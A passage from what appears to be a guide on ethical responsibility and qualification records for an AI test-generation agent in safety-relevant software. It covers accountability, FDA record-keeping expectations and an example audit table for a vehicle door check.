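In *Ethical Challenges and Software Test Automation* (2025), Strandberg, Enoiu and Frasheri developed a questionnaire on nine ethical themes, one of them human control and responsibility. According to Enoiu's summary, the work covers how people would detect inadequate performance and who is responsible for it. The 54 survey participants broadly agreed that explainability, privacy and technical risks are important, but the researchers found that risks to people received too little consideration.

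Responsibility is harder to assign for underperformance than for a crash because there may be no incident to investigate. *Ethical AI-Powered Regression Test Selection* (Strandberg, Frasheri and Enoiu, 2021) describes a hypothetical tool that should raise the priority of skipped tests after a week but, because of a programming error, waits a month. Every nightly report looks normal, but some faults stay hidden three weeks longer.

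The manufacturer remains responsible to regulators. The FDA leaves it to manufacturers to choose adequate assurance activities, and the Forum says that buyers of a tool with a ready-made qualification package still have to establish that it suits their own environment. Inside the company, one named person should answer for the agent's permissions and another for accepting its tests. Somebody also needs the authority to withdraw the agent when it starts missing planted faults. Naming these people helps little if they cannot judge the work. An engineer who signs off 400 tests in an afternoon cannot keep up with the agent, and Strandberg and colleagues point out that this can make a tool opaque even if it explains every decision.

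### Records for an assessor

The FDA recommends recording the software's intended use, the risk analysis, the testing, any problems and how the team resolved them, a conclusion, and who did the work and when. It prefers system logs and audit trails to screenshots and paper. A test agent needs a few additions, because the assessor also has to know which version of the agent did the work and what it could change. For the van's door, the file might contain the following:

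| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Draft unit tests for `may_open`, with no write access to the product |
| Classification | TI2, TD1 and therefore TCL1, with the reasons for TD1 |
| Agent version | The model, instructions, tools and memory at the time |
| Source of expected results | The 5 km/h requirement and the sensor's data sheet, which gives the unit |
| Independent check | An engineer's list of cases, made before opening the agent's tests, and the planted faults that the suite missed |
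| Test results | The runner's full output for the released version, including failures, skips and retries, signed so that later changes are detectable |
| Changes to tests | Every edit and deletion since the last assessment, with the reason and who approved it |
| Changes to the agent | Every new model or instruction, and which checks the team repeated |
| Problems and decision | What went wrong, how the team resolved it, and who accepted the result and when |

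The assessor should be able to get from the requirement to the test, and then to the run, in a few steps. Strandberg and colleagues recall the accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Logging error messages was not enough, because the machine produced so many that operators stopped noticing them and couldn't trace them to the documentation. An assessor given an agent's complete log without an index could have the same trouble.
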